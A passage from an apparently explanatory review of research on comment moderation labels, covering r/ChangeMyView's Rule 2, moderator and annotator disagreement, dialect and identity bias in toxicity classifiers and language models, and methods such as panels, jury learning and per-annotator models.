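
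The moderators therefore seem to share a standard that members only partly know. But the sample is small, and 20 of its comments should have been easy to judge, because no user had reported them and no moderator had removed them.

The moderators' advantage almost disappeared when Koshy and colleagues compared both groups with the original decisions. Moderators disagreed with 26% of these, and members with 30%. Whoever made the original decision could open the whole thread, and may have given a warning before removing anything. The pilot's layout also confused some moderators. Whatever the reason, a researcher who uses the log as labels is relying on decisions that the forum's own moderators would often not repeat.

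Koshy and colleagues cite a higher disagreement rate of 23% from Elizabeth Lucas and colleagues' 2019 audit of moderators' decisions. The two rates don't show which team was more consistent, because one team may have had a larger share of borderline comments.

Agreement looks much higher when moderators only review someone else's decision. Koshy and colleagues describe a study of Slashdot, a technology news site, in which moderators called 92% of one another's decisions fair. However, a moderator who considers a decision fair might still have made the opposite one if they had seen the comment first.

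### Why reported comments overstate disagreement

At least two people already disagree about a reported comment, because its author thought it was acceptable and whoever reported it did not. Comments that everyone considers harmless are rarely reported. Suppose users report 5% of all comments, and pairs of members disagree on 37% of those but on only 2% of the rest. Pairs would then disagree on about 4% of all comments on the forum.

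Clear rules could make the reported comments even harder to judge. If users know that moderators will remove "You're an idiot", fewer will write it, and a larger share of reports will concern borderline comments. Koshy and colleagues suggest this as one reason members predicted the moderators' decisions so badly, even though the forum publishes detailed guidance and explains most removals.

The survey is therefore a poor measure of how much members disagree about ordinary comments. It is more useful for judging moderation data, because reported comments make up most of the moderators' work and always have a decision.

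### Disputes in public moderation logs

Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, studied disagreement using moderators' existing decisions instead of asking people to relabel comments. They collected 4.3 million removals and approvals, made over the five years to November 2022, from 24 subreddits that publish their moderation logs. Most of these subreddits are about politics or other controversial subjects. A case is disputed if at least two moderators took opposite actions on it. Moderators can be bots, such as filters that remove comments containing certain words.

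Disputed cases accounted for 578,000 actions, or 13.5% of the total. Each disputed case involves at least two actions, so these cases cover at most 289,000 comments, about 8% of the 3.7 million in the logs.

Many of these disputes were between a person and a word filter. Alipour and colleagues report that 87% of disputed sequences began with a bot and ended with a human moderator. In 93% of those, the human approved what the bot had removed. One filter removed a comment because the word "entrenched" contains "tren", which the filter used as a sign of transgender topics. A reversal like this corrects a crude filter and doesn't show that two people understood a rule differently.

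The 87% figure calls for some caution, because human moderators alone accounted for 54% of the disputed actions. Both figures can be right only if disputes among humans involved, on average, well over ten times as many actions as disputes with a bot.

When one human moderator overruled another, the one who overruled had served 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues take this as a sign that experienced moderators correct less experienced ones. But 51 days is a small difference among people who may have moderated for years, and the longer-serving moderator's decision is not necessarily the right one.

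The logs also miss a lot of disagreement, because they show it only when a moderator reviews a colleague's decision and reverses it. Many "undisputed" decisions were probably never checked. The r/ChangeMyView pilot is much smaller, but two moderators judged each comment, so it is a better guide to how often moderators disagree.

### Which rules are most disputed

Moderators and bots gave usable reasons for only 594,000 comments. Alipour and colleagues sorted these reasons into categories and set aside comments that were in the log only because their whole thread was under review.

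Trolling made up almost 10% of the disputed cases but only 5% of the undisputed ones. Hate speech (9% of disputed cases), harassment (7%) and brigading (8%), in which users of one subreddit descend on another, were also more common when cases were disputed. Rules about format, such as limits on title length, caused few disputes because they are easy to check.

There is no separate figure for incivility. The closest category is harassment, which is among the more disputed kinds of rule, but moderators may have recorded some rude comments as trolling or hate speech. Deciding whether someone is trolling also requires guessing their intent, as does deciding whether a remark is passive-aggressive.

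Labels can be wrong even when few people dispute them. In political subreddits, bots removed comments for words such as "idiot", including one whose writer described themselves as "scrolling comments like an idiot". Human moderators there rarely reversed such removals, so a classifier trained on the moderation logs would learn to treat "idiot" as a violation no matter whom it describes.

### Language models on disputed cases

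Alipour and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict the final decision. They chose 24,000 cases, half of them disputed and half ending in removal, and gave each model the subreddit's description, its rules and the comment. The table shows the models' macro-F1. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Model | Undisputed, humans only | Disputed, humans only | Disputed, with a bot | Undisputed, with a bot |
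|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

Every model did worse when human moderators had disagreed with each other. When humans had reversed a bot, the models did nearly as well as on undisputed human decisions, probably because the bot's mistakes were often obvious. But even the best score, 0.61, is poor. The models also did badly on undisputed cases involving bots, so something besides disagreement must also make decisions hard to predict. All six models are small or dated by the standards of late 2026.

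Alipour and colleagues argue that better models may not solve the problem, because the disputed comments contain too little information. As evidence, they trained a classifier on the comments and measured how much a comment's text raised the probability it assigned to the final decision. For some comments, the text lowered that probability. For example, moderators removed a cheerful remark about "buying in my downtime at work", but the classifier put the chance of removal at about 9% with the text and 50% without it.

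Nothing in that remark explains why moderators removed it. The reason may lie in the rest of the thread or in the writer's history, which neither the classifier nor the language models saw. The experiment shows that the comment and the rules are often not enough to predict the decision. It does not show how well a stronger model would do with the context moderators have.

### What members think of Rule 2 enforcement

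Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2022), in *Thread With Caution*, asked 47 members of r/ChangeMyView about the enforcement of Rule 2. The members had spent a month testing a browser tool that warns users when a conversation is becoming tense. They could agree with several statements:

| Statement about enforcement | Members who agreed |
|---|---|
| I am satisfied with it | 28 |
| It needs to be more transparent | 16 |
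| It is not strict enough | 9 |
| It is too strict | 7 |
| It is biased | 6 |
| Bad decisions are too hard to overturn | 4 |

Most of these members were satisfied, although people who volunteer to test such a tool probably care more about civility than most. Those who complained about strictness were almost evenly split between wanting more comments removed and wanting fewer removed. One member asked for more consistency, complaining that removals came long after a conversation had turned to insults.

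Thirty-two of the 47 members had at some point posted a comment that they later regretted because it could seem offensive or uncivil. Moderators removed the comment in only four cases, the members deleted it themselves in 19, and it stayed up in nine. Comments like those 19 are often missing from moderation datasets. Koshy and colleagues, for example, dropped any comment that its author had deleted. Comments like the nine that stayed up would either have no moderator decision or count as acceptable, even though their authors regretted them.

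### What inconsistency does to a dataset

Suppose 100 comments are much like the Marxist comment, and six in ten moderators would remove each of them. If one moderator handles each comment, about 60 will be labelled "removed" and 40 "approved". The log won't show that any of these decisions was close.

If cases reach moderators at random, a classifier with enough examples can still learn to score such comments at about 0.6. But moderators choose their cases, so if a strict moderator handles most of the threads about religion, a classifier may learn that the forum is stricter about religion than about other topics.

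Inconsistency also limits how accurate a classifier can appear. Imagine a perfect classifier that always gives the answer most moderators would give. If a share *m* of moderators would decide a case the other way, the classifier will differ from a randomly chosen moderator with probability *m*. Two randomly chosen moderators will disagree with probability 2*m*(1 − *m*). For the 14% disagreement in the r/ChangeMyView pilot, this gives:

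2*m*(1 − *m*) = 0.14, so *m* ≈ 0.076

If every comment is equally contentious, the perfect classifier would therefore be about 92% accurate when a researcher tests it against single decisions. If moderators instead split evenly on 28% of comments and agreed on the rest, they would still disagree 14% of the time, but the classifier would be wrong on half of the contentious comments and only 86% accurate. For the 23% disagreement in the Lucas audit, the accuracy limit is 87% under the first assumption and 77% under the second.

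A classifier that scored 85% against such a log might already have learned nearly all of the team's shared standard. If it scored 95%, it would probably also have learned something else, such as the habits of the moderators who handled most of the cases. Researchers can raise the limit on a classifier's score by collecting several decisions for each test comment, and some train models that keep each annotator's judgments separate.

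### Panels

The simplest remedy is to have three moderators vote. If one in ten moderators would disagree with the rest about a case, a single moderator gives the minority answer 10% of the time, but a panel of three does so only about 3% of the time. A panel helps much less when moderators are closely divided. If six in ten would remove the Marxist comment, the chance of the minority answer falls only from 40% to 35%.

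Panels also take up volunteers' time, and about 60% of Rule 2 cases in the *Venire* simulation had to go to one. Koshy and colleagues suggest juries of ordinary members as a less demanding alternative. Juries would give members a say in how the rules are enforced, but members disagree with each other more than moderators do and favour fewer removals, so juries would probably also change the standard for removal. Their decisions would also depend on who served, because the most active members supported the rules more strongly, while those with more removed comments supported them less.

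### Discussion between annotators

Annotators can also discuss difficult comments. *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team including Jigsaw researchers built the Bridging Benchmark, a set of 11,973 Civil Comments labelled for qualities that help or hinder conversation across political divides. Seven raters worked on it in two groups for ten weeks. They had three 90-minute training sessions, then met weekly to compare their reasons for labels they had found difficult.

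The table uses Krippendorff's alpha to compare their agreement with that of crowdworkers who had labelled similar qualities in an earlier dataset without any discussion.

| Quality | Crowdworkers | Raters who met weekly |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Curiosity | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| Empathy | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Alienation | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Moral outrage | 0.30 | 0.53 |

Alpha was 0.25 higher on average. None of these qualities is plain rudeness, but alienation is the closest to hostility, since it covers language that treats opponents as inferior or less than human.

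The discussions do not fully explain the higher agreement. The two groups labelled different comments, and the team had used a model to find comments likely to show the qualities, which can raise alpha by making those qualities less rare. The team had also interviewed candidates and hired those who could explain their reasoning. None of the raters who answered a survey placed themselves at or to the right of the political centre, so similar views may partly explain their agreement. Chen and Zhang found that discussion and new guidelines reduced disagreement by 11% on the most disputed comments, which suggests a real but smaller benefit.

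Discussion can also raise agreement by getting the minority to give in. If the two raters who think "Marxist" is harmless stop objecting, alpha rises, but the label does not reflect readers' views of the word any more accurately.

### Revising the rule after hard cases

Disagreements can also show where a guideline needs changing. Before hiring the seven raters, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues ran two pilot studies with 40 crowdworkers each. In the first, alpha ranged from 0.09 to 0.25 across the qualities. The team then refined the definitions, and in the second pilot alpha rose for almost every quality, to between 0.12 and 0.43.

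This is more encouraging than the result from Price and colleagues, who found that more precise definitions did not help. But agreement was still low, and some of the increase may have come from changes in the workers or the posts. The hired raters kept finding new problems with the definitions weeks after they started work, when the team had already fixed the wording, so a short pilot is unlikely to reveal every gap.

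r/ChangeMyView has revised its own rules in a similar way. A moderator told Koshy and colleagues that the forum adopted Rule 3 because so many users disagreed that accusations of bad faith were inherently rude. With a separate rule, moderators no longer have to decide whether "You're just trolling" is hostile before they remove it. Members remain unconvinced, however. They gave Rule 3 the lowest support of the five, and agreed about comments reported under it no better than they did about rudeness.

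## Whose comments get labelled hostile

On r/ChangeMyView, "Immigrants are lazy" does not break Rule 2 unless the writer is clearly aiming at someone in the thread. "You're a bit slow" breaks the rule because it insults another user. An annotator who labels the first comment acceptable and the second hostile has applied the rule correctly. But the rule protects people in the thread better than the groups they discuss, and labels based on it have the same imbalance.

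Annotators can add their own bias. They may find a harmless comment rude because they don't know how the writer's community uses certain words. Or they may understand the comment but judge it by norms that other readers don't share. The table gives an invented example of each problem.

| Source of bias | Example | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule protects only some people | "Immigrants are lazy" stays up, but "You're a bit slow" does not | It persists even if annotators apply the rule perfectly |
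| Annotators misread some speech | They take "He ain't never read that damn bill" as aggressive | Labels change when annotators learn how the writer's community talks |
| Annotators share one group's norms | A panel without gay members sees no harm in "Homosexuality is unnatural" | Labels change when different people do the labelling |

### Whom the rule leaves out

The forum permits offensive views so that people can argue against them, but users debate some groups more than others. A forum with many threads about immigration and few about dentistry will contain far more permitted insults to immigrants than to dentists, even though Rule 2 mentions neither group.

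The Straight Dope Message Board has the same gap. Its terms of service, as quoted by a user named Max, forbid insults to other posters but exempt "off-board individuals".

Site-wide rules narrow the gap on r/ChangeMyView, since Reddit bans users and communities that "promote hate based on identity or vulnerability". But someone who labels comments only for Rule 2 will still mark a hateful remark about an absent group as acceptable. A researcher who later uses that label to measure hostility will count the remark as harmless.

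### Dialect

Annotators often misjudge African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. Words that sound rude in other kinds of English can be neutral in these dialects. "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday", but Perspective gave the first a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%, as Sap, Card and colleagues report in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019).

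Researchers examined two widely used collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, one of about 25,000 tweets and one of about 100,000. They used a program to estimate, from the words in each tweet, how likely it was to be in African American English. This estimate correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection (0.42) and with "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

These correlations don't prove that annotators misjudged any tweets. The smaller collection started with a search for 1,000 terms from a hate speech database, so its dialect tweets are probably not typical of the dialect.

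Sap and colleagues ran an experiment that gives better evidence. Three groups of crowdworkers judged 1,351 tweets from both collections, with five judgements per tweet in each group. The first group saw only the tweet. The second also saw its estimated dialect and was told to treat dialect as a sign of the writer's race. The third was asked to consider the writer's likely race directly. The table shows how many answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

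| Extra information | Offensive to someone | Offensive to the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Every drop was statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. All three groups saw the same tweets, so some of the original "yes" answers depended on what annotators had failed to consider. The size of the misreading is less certain. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have answered leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of knowing about a dialect from the effect of thinking about race, because the instructions for both groups mentioned race.

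Classifiers made the problem worse. Among tweets that annotators had considered inoffensive, a classifier the team trained on the smaller collection flagged 46% of those in African American English and 9% of those in the English typical of white users. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a similar bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026).

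Newer language models show the same bias as those older classifiers. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 20 messages. Each message was written with the same content in standard American English and in African American English. Eighteen models labelled the African American English versions toxic more often, and the average difference across all 19 was 9 percentage points. All 19 rated those versions angrier, by an average of 15 points.

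Törnberg used only twenty messages and wrote the dialect versions by adding documented features such as "ain't", so these versions may not resemble what people post. But because the versions of each message had matched content, Törnberg did not have to assume, as Sap and colleagues did in earlier work, that tweets in one dialect are on average no more toxic than tweets in another.

Names affected the models' labels much less. When Törnberg changed only the first name in a short biography from a typically white one to a typically Black one, models labelled the person aggressive about one percentage point more often. Pseudonyms like those in *Venire* hide any clue in a name but not the way someone writes.

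### Identity words and sarcasm

A classifier can miss hostility expressed in polished language while penalising harmless words. In *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) compared the Perspective classifier with human readers on three television programmes from February 2019. For each of 17 days, one reader read the three transcripts and marked uncivil remarks. Perspective scored every speaker's turn, and the team counted turns that scored at least 0.5.

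| Programme | Uncivil remarks per episode (reader) | Toxic turns per episode (Perspective) |
|---|---|---|
| *Hannity* (Fox News) | 4.5 | 6.2 |
| *The Rachel Maddow Show* (MSNBC) | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| *PBS NewsHour* | 0.3 | 1.4 |

Perspective therefore ranked the politest programme as the second most uncivil. Pairs of new readers then rated 219 excerpts of about 200 words each, and their ratings put the programmes in the same order as the first reader's. Across the excerpts, the new readers' ratings correlated with Perspective's scores at 0.51.

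Perspective missed much of the incivility on MSNBC because it was sarcastic. In one excerpt, the speaker jokes that the president will soon announce he has invented baseball. Readers rated the excerpt 7.6 out of 10 for incivility, while Perspective scored it 0.10 out of 1. On PBS, by contrast, guests used strong words without being uncivil to anyone. A teacher whose school had suffered a shooting called arming teachers the "stupidest" idea she had ever heard.

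To find other causes, the team put 2,671 words from the programmes into five neutral sentences such as "They whispered ___ to themselves." "Gay", "Muslim" and "women" each raised the score of at least one sentence to 0.5 or more, even though Jigsaw had altered Perspective to reduce such errors. Another 325 inoffensive words, including "Black", "Catholic", "she" and "you", raised the scores by less. In 2026, large language models still flag too many comments containing "you".

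On a debate forum, these errors would count against people who write about their own lives. A user who mentions being gay while arguing about marriage law would get a higher toxicity score than one who makes the same argument without using the word. A sarcastic reply to either user might go undetected.

The readers are also an imperfect standard. Hede and colleagues hired undergraduates at one American university, and people of a different age or political outlook might have ranked the three programmes differently.

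### Annotators' beliefs

Annotators' beliefs affect their labels most when a post is about race. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swearing that was not aimed at anyone. Participants also answered questions about their politics and beliefs, including a standard set that measures racist beliefs.

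People who scored higher on racist beliefs found the prejudiced posts, such as "Where is white history month?", less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so the score accounts for about a third of the variation in ratings. For swearing, the strongest correlation was with traditional values (0.25), and people who held these more strongly found the posts more offensive.

The results for African American English were much weaker. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* summarises the 641-person study as showing that annotators with racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic. But the correlation between those beliefs and ratings of racism was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation, and the beliefs were not significantly linked to ratings of offensiveness. In a second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, conservatives rated posts in the dialect as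 somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberals did.

Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the dialect. Only 13% of the 641 participants were Black, so the study could have missed a small difference. Still, hiring more Black annotators may not remove the bias against the dialect.

Sap and colleagues wanted personal opinions, so they gave participants no rule to apply. The question about white history month doesn't insult any user, so an annotator following Rule 2 should leave it up, whatever their beliefs. The rule reduces the influence of annotators' views of racism, but it does so by allowing the comment, including in threads where Black users will read it.

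### Experience of harassment

The largest study of who finds comments toxic is *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, by Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021). Its 17,280 American raters judged 20 comments each. Five people rated each comment, and they disagreed at least slightly on 85% of the comments. The study produced the general toxicity dataset that Koshy and colleagues used to test *Venire*.

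The team then estimated how each characteristic of a rater changed the odds of calling a comment at least moderately toxic, with the other characteristics held constant. Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. The last column converts the odds into percentages, assuming that the comparison group calls 29% of comments toxic, the average in the dataset.

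| Rater | Compared with | Odds ratio | Share called toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 | 43% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 40% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 | 38% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 35% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 | 32% |
| Conservative | Liberal | 1.02 | 29% |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.78 | 24% |

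All these differences are statistically significant except the one between conservatives and liberals. Being a target and being a witness have opposite effects. Kumar and colleagues suggest that targets sympathise with other victims, while witnesses get used to abuse or compare new comments with worse ones. If so, moderators who read hostile comments every day may become less sensitive than the users they protect. But participants reported these experiences after rating the comments, so the comments may have influenced what they remembered or counted as toxic.

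The averages also don't show which comments each group objected to. Very religious raters and LGBTQ+ raters both flagged more comments than others did, but they may have flagged different ones. Conservatives and liberals could flag the same number of comments and agree on few of them. Adding "more sensitive" annotators to a panel therefore doesn't determine which group's objections the labels will reflect.

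### Members of a group and outsiders

Asking people to rate comments about their own group gives a more direct test. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) gave 25,500 comments from the Civil Comments dataset to three pools of American raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people in neither group. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest were a general sample. Five people from each pool rated every comment.

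On average, the pools differed little. The odds of a "toxic" rating were about 4% lower in the control pool than in the LGBTQ pool, and the African American pool did not differ significantly from the control pool. The gap was larger for threats, where the control pool's odds were 29% lower than the African American pool's. But the control pool gave slightly more "insult" ratings than the African American pool.

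The pools' ratings differed little on average but a lot on particular comments. The average toxicity ratings of the control pool and each of the other pools differed by at least one point on a four-point scale for about 12% of comments. Of these comments, 71% mentioned one of the groups, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools' averages matched. However, two randomly chosen sets of five raters would also differ by a point on some comments, and Goyal and colleagues did not measure how many.

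The team published some of the most disputed comments. One, about a man who shot two police officers, reads, "Let me guess, he's 'mentally ill,' not a terrorist, because he's white." All five control raters called it toxic, but none of the African American raters did. The ratings were reversed for a comment observing that a news story failed to mention that "the killer was black and the victims were white", which all five African American raters and no control raters called toxic. Four of the five control raters also called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, but no LGBTQ rater did.

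*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to eight groups, with 6,822 posts and 828 annotators. For each post, three members of the group it was about and three outsiders judged whether it would be toxic to that group. The two sides disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jews. In posts about Asians, the reverse was more common.

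The question may explain part of this pattern because it required outsiders to guess how other people would feel. The posts also came from a language model, which wrote them for an earlier dataset, and GPT-4o added surrounding comments to 4,302 of them. Agreement was also low, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.30 and 0.47 depending on the group, so any two panels of three annotators would have disagreed about many posts.

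Outsiders may therefore remove harmless remarks by members of a group they are trying to protect, and may miss insults that those members recognise at once.

Under a majority vote, the outsiders' view is likely to prevail. Koshy and colleagues cite Blackwell and colleagues' argument that majority labels can reinforce the viewpoints of dominant social groups. For example, if 13% of annotators belong to a minority and each comment gets five annotators at random, about half of the comments will have no annotator from the minority, and fewer than 2% will have the three needed for a majority. Even if every member of the minority found a comment hostile, they would almost never decide its label without support from other annotators.

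### Justified anger

Suppose someone posts on r/ChangeMyView that gay couples should not be allowed to adopt, and a gay father replies, "You're a bigot, and my kids are fine." Under Rule 2, moderators would remove the reply and leave the post.

Critics of civility rules see this as silencing justified anger. The poster can stay calm easily, because nobody is questioning the poster's right to have a family. The father must either hide how serious the matter is to him or lose his comment. He cannot plead provocation, because "They started it" is no excuse under the rule, which would not treat the poster as having started it anyway.

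Defenders reply that a rule about conduct does not favour a viewpoint. If the poster called the father a pervert, moderators would remove that too. The father may not insult the poster, but he may call the view bigoted and explain what it would do to his children, because the forum's full guidance allows harsh labels for views.

An exception for justified anger would also be hard to apply. Someone who believes that abortion kills children may be as angry as the father and as sure of being right. Moderators would have to decide which of them deserves the exception, and on a forum for contested opinions that would mean taking sides.

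The rule's wording treats everyone the same, as its defenders say, but that doesn't guarantee equal enforcement or an equal burden. Moderators might find an insult ruder when they dislike the opinion behind it. Even if they don't, people whose own lives are under debate may have to hold back more often than those who argue out of curiosity.

Rule 2 does allow a lot of anger at people outside the conversation. The father may call a senator a bigot, or say worse about the politicians who wrote the adoption law. A rule that protects everybody, such as the *Guardian*'s ban on personal attacks, would forbid this. Rule 2's narrow scope leaves absent minorities open to insult, but it also lets their members speak harshly about the powerful.

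The disputed comments from Goyal and colleagues partly support the critics, because they show outsiders labelling complaints about racism as toxic. But the team picked them from the 100 comments with the largest disagreements, so they don't show how often this happens. The raters also used Jigsaw's definition of toxicity rather than Rule 2, which would allow the remark about the white gunman because it insults no user. The examples are therefore better evidence against general toxicity labels than against Rule 2.

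To test whether moderators on r/ChangeMyView enforce the rules evenly, researchers could write pairs of comments that contain the same insult but defend opposite opinions, and randomly give each moderator one comment from each pair. If moderators consistently removed comments defending one opinion more often, that would show they don't treat the opinions alike.

To measure the burden, researchers would need a random sample of all comments, including those nobody reported. They could record each writer's opinion and whether the writer claims to belong to the group under discussion, then compare reports and removals among equally hostile comments. Reports matter because users in the majority could bias the outcome by reporting their opponents more often. Researchers could also track whether people whose comments are removed post a politer version or give up.

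Neither of the studies by Koshy and colleagues answers these questions. The 2023 study has much of the data needed. But when Koshy and colleagues surveyed members, they collected background data on account age, recent activity, removed comments and moderator status, not on race, gender or politics. To protect privacy, they also remove each comment's text and author from the data they release, so other researchers can't classify the opinions.

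A few members surveyed by Chang and colleagues called enforcement of Rule 2 biased, but this result doesn't show whom the bias favours. Members with more removed comments supported the rules less, perhaps because they were treated unfairly or because they dislike rules they often break.

Better data could show whether moderators enforce the rule evenly and whom it burdens most, but not how much extra restraint a forum may fairly ask of some users to keep everyone talking.

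### Better guidelines or different annotators

It is up to the forum to decide what Rule 2 covers, and new annotators would not change that. Dataset builders can at least show what the rule leaves out by asking annotators whom each comment insults, as in the Wikipedia dataset. Later users could then distinguish comments that contain no insult from those whose insults the rule allows.

Guidelines can prevent many misreadings. They could state that swearing breaks the rule only when the writer aims it at another user, and that naming a group is not an attack on it. In one post in *Annotators with Attitudes*, the writer complains that mosquito bites "fucking hurt". Under such a guideline, even an annotator who hates swearing would have no reason to label that post hostile. Harmless examples in several dialects would also help, as long as they vary enough that annotators don't learn to rely on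 a feature the examples share by accident.

Telling annotators which dialect a tweet is in helps only partly. In the 2019 experiment, annotators who had this information still considered a third of the tweets in African American English offensive to someone. Some of those tweets may really have been offensive. But an annotator who knows that a phrase is in dialect may still not know what it means, and needs a colleague who does. A short test of familiarity with the dialect would probably identify annotators who understand it better than a question about their race.

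For descriptive labels, which record how readers react, the choice of annotators matters most. Researchers cannot specify in a guideline how an insult should feel to an LGBTQ+ reader, so they have to recruit the people whose reactions they want to know about and report each group's reactions separately.

Under Rule 2, annotators' backgrounds matter most for indirect insults. Suppose a user mentions being Black, and someone replies, "You're surprisingly articulate." Many annotators would see a compliment, but someone who has heard the remark before is more likely to notice the implication that Black people usually aren't articulate. A guideline can't list every phrase of this kind.

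Instructions and rater selection may narrow the differences between groups. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, LGBTQ+ raters had 64% higher odds of calling a comment toxic than other raters. In the study by Goyal and colleagues, they had only about 4% higher odds than the control pool. Raters in the second study received a definition and had to answer at least 75% of the screening questions correctly. But the two studies also used different comments and age groups, so the definition and screening may explain little of the difference between their results.

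A fairer test would have members of a group and outsiders label the same comments, randomly assigning half of each pool to Rule 2 and half to the general toxicity question. If the pools agreed under Rule 2 but not under the toxicity question, better instructions would be enough to resolve the disagreement over those comments. If they still disagreed under Rule 2, the forum would have to choose whose labels to use.

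## What moderation models learn from the labels

Moderators often remove comments that complain about moderators, so a classifier trained on their decisions can learn to penalise any mention of a moderator. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) trained a separate classifier for each of 60 subreddits. They then tested the classifiers on 50 comments, written by chatbots for the test, that mentioned a "mod" without criticising anyone. Sixteen of the 60 classifiers flagged all 50 comments.

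In 16% of the subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the data that contained "mod". But half of all the comments in the data were removed ones, whereas moderators typically remove about 5% of comments on Reddit. The ratio of removed to remaining comments was therefore 19 times as high in the data as on the site. After correcting for this, a subreddit with a 90% removal rate for comments containing "mod" (odds of 9 to 1) would have removed about a third of them (odds of 9 to 19).

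### Phrases that predict removal

Kim and colleagues also used the classifiers to score short phrases on their own, from 0 to 1. In r/politics, "Russian" scored 0.96 because users there had accused each other of being Russian spies. The removals date from May 2016 to March 2017, around a US presidential election. A moderator would know that the accusation was the problem, but a classifier that learned the word would penalise ordinary news about Russia.

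Among phrases typical of personal attacks, direct insults to someone's intelligence, such as "you are an idiot", had the highest average score, 0.84. Phrases that can undermine someone's competence, such as "you have no idea", averaged 0.56, which is close to neutral because removed comments made up half of the training data.

The low score is partly correct, because "you have no idea" is often harmless. But the classifiers were not given the previous comment, which might show whether the phrase was a sneer. A forum that trained a classifier this way to enforce Rule 2 would probably catch most overt insults but miss much of the passive aggression, even if its moderators had removed both kinds of comment.

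### Minority readings

Merging annotators' votes into a majority label before training makes the classifier's scores more extreme. Suppose one reader in five finds a certain kind of comment hostile. If five randomly chosen annotators judge each comment of this kind, at least three will call it hostile only about 6% of the time. A classifier that learned the majority labels perfectly would therefore score these comments at about 0.06, while one that learned the individual votes perfectly would score them at 0.20.

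If two in five readers find a remark hostile, its score would be 0.32 with majority voting and 0.40 without it. Majority voting underrepresents minority views, and the proportional loss is greatest for the views that the fewest people hold.

Training on individual votes preserves the share of annotators who objected to a remark but not who they were. A score of 0.20 could mean that a fifth of the annotators in every group objected, or that everyone in a group making up a fifth of the annotators objected and nobody else did.

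Some researchers therefore train models to predict each annotator's label separately. The best-known example is *Jury Learning* (2022), by Mitchell Gordon, Michelle Lam and colleagues, who used Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings. Their model takes a comment and an annotator's identity and background, and predicts how that annotator would rate the comment. A developer then specifies a jury, such as twelve people, six of them women. The system draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts their ratings and combines those ratings into a verdict. When Gordon and colleagues asked practitioners to compose juries, they chose diverse ones, which changed 14% of the classifications.

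Suppose 70% of gay annotators and 20% of other annotators would call a certain comment hostile. If a tenth of the annotators are gay, 25% of the votes will be "hostile" on average, and the majority label will usually be "acceptable". A jury of twelve with six gay members would raise the expected share to 45%, and one with eight would raise it to 53%, a majority. The developer can see how the verdict depends on the jury, which a majority label doesn't show, but still has to decide which jury suits the forum.

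The jurors' votes are also only predictions. The *Venire* model, which likewise predicts individual labels, got about 73% of them right. Most people in the Kumar dataset rated just 20 comments, which is little evidence of each person's taste, so a model has to rely partly on group membership. It could then wrongly predict that a gay annotator shares an opinion common among gay annotators.

### Datasets that share a name

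A developer who needs more training data may combine several datasets labelled for "toxicity". Paula Fortuna, Juan Soler-Company and Leo Wanner examined six public datasets of hateful, toxic and abusive language in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (2020). They found that researchers used many different definitions for equivalent concepts, and concluded that most of the datasets were incompatible.

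In gaming research, toxicity can mean any disruptive behaviour. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) defines it more narrowly as incivility towards other participants in a conversation, which is close to Rule 2. A classifier trained on both kinds of data would receive contradictory labels for a player who ruins a match without insulting anybody.

Jigsaw's published definition of toxicity for Perspective requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, annotators could apply the label if either condition held. A crude joke that would drive nobody away could therefore count as toxic in the training data but not under the published definition.

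Using the score for a different concept adds to the error. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress, in which Perspective's scores matched human labels for political incivility poorly at every threshold. The best F1 was 0.33. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score is 1 for a perfect classifier and low if either precision or recall is low. Perspective's low F1 here doesn't show that it failed to measure toxicity, because the tweets were labeled for something else. A high score on another Jigsaw dataset would also prove little, because the labels would come from much the same annotation scheme as the training data.

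### Giving a model the forum's rules

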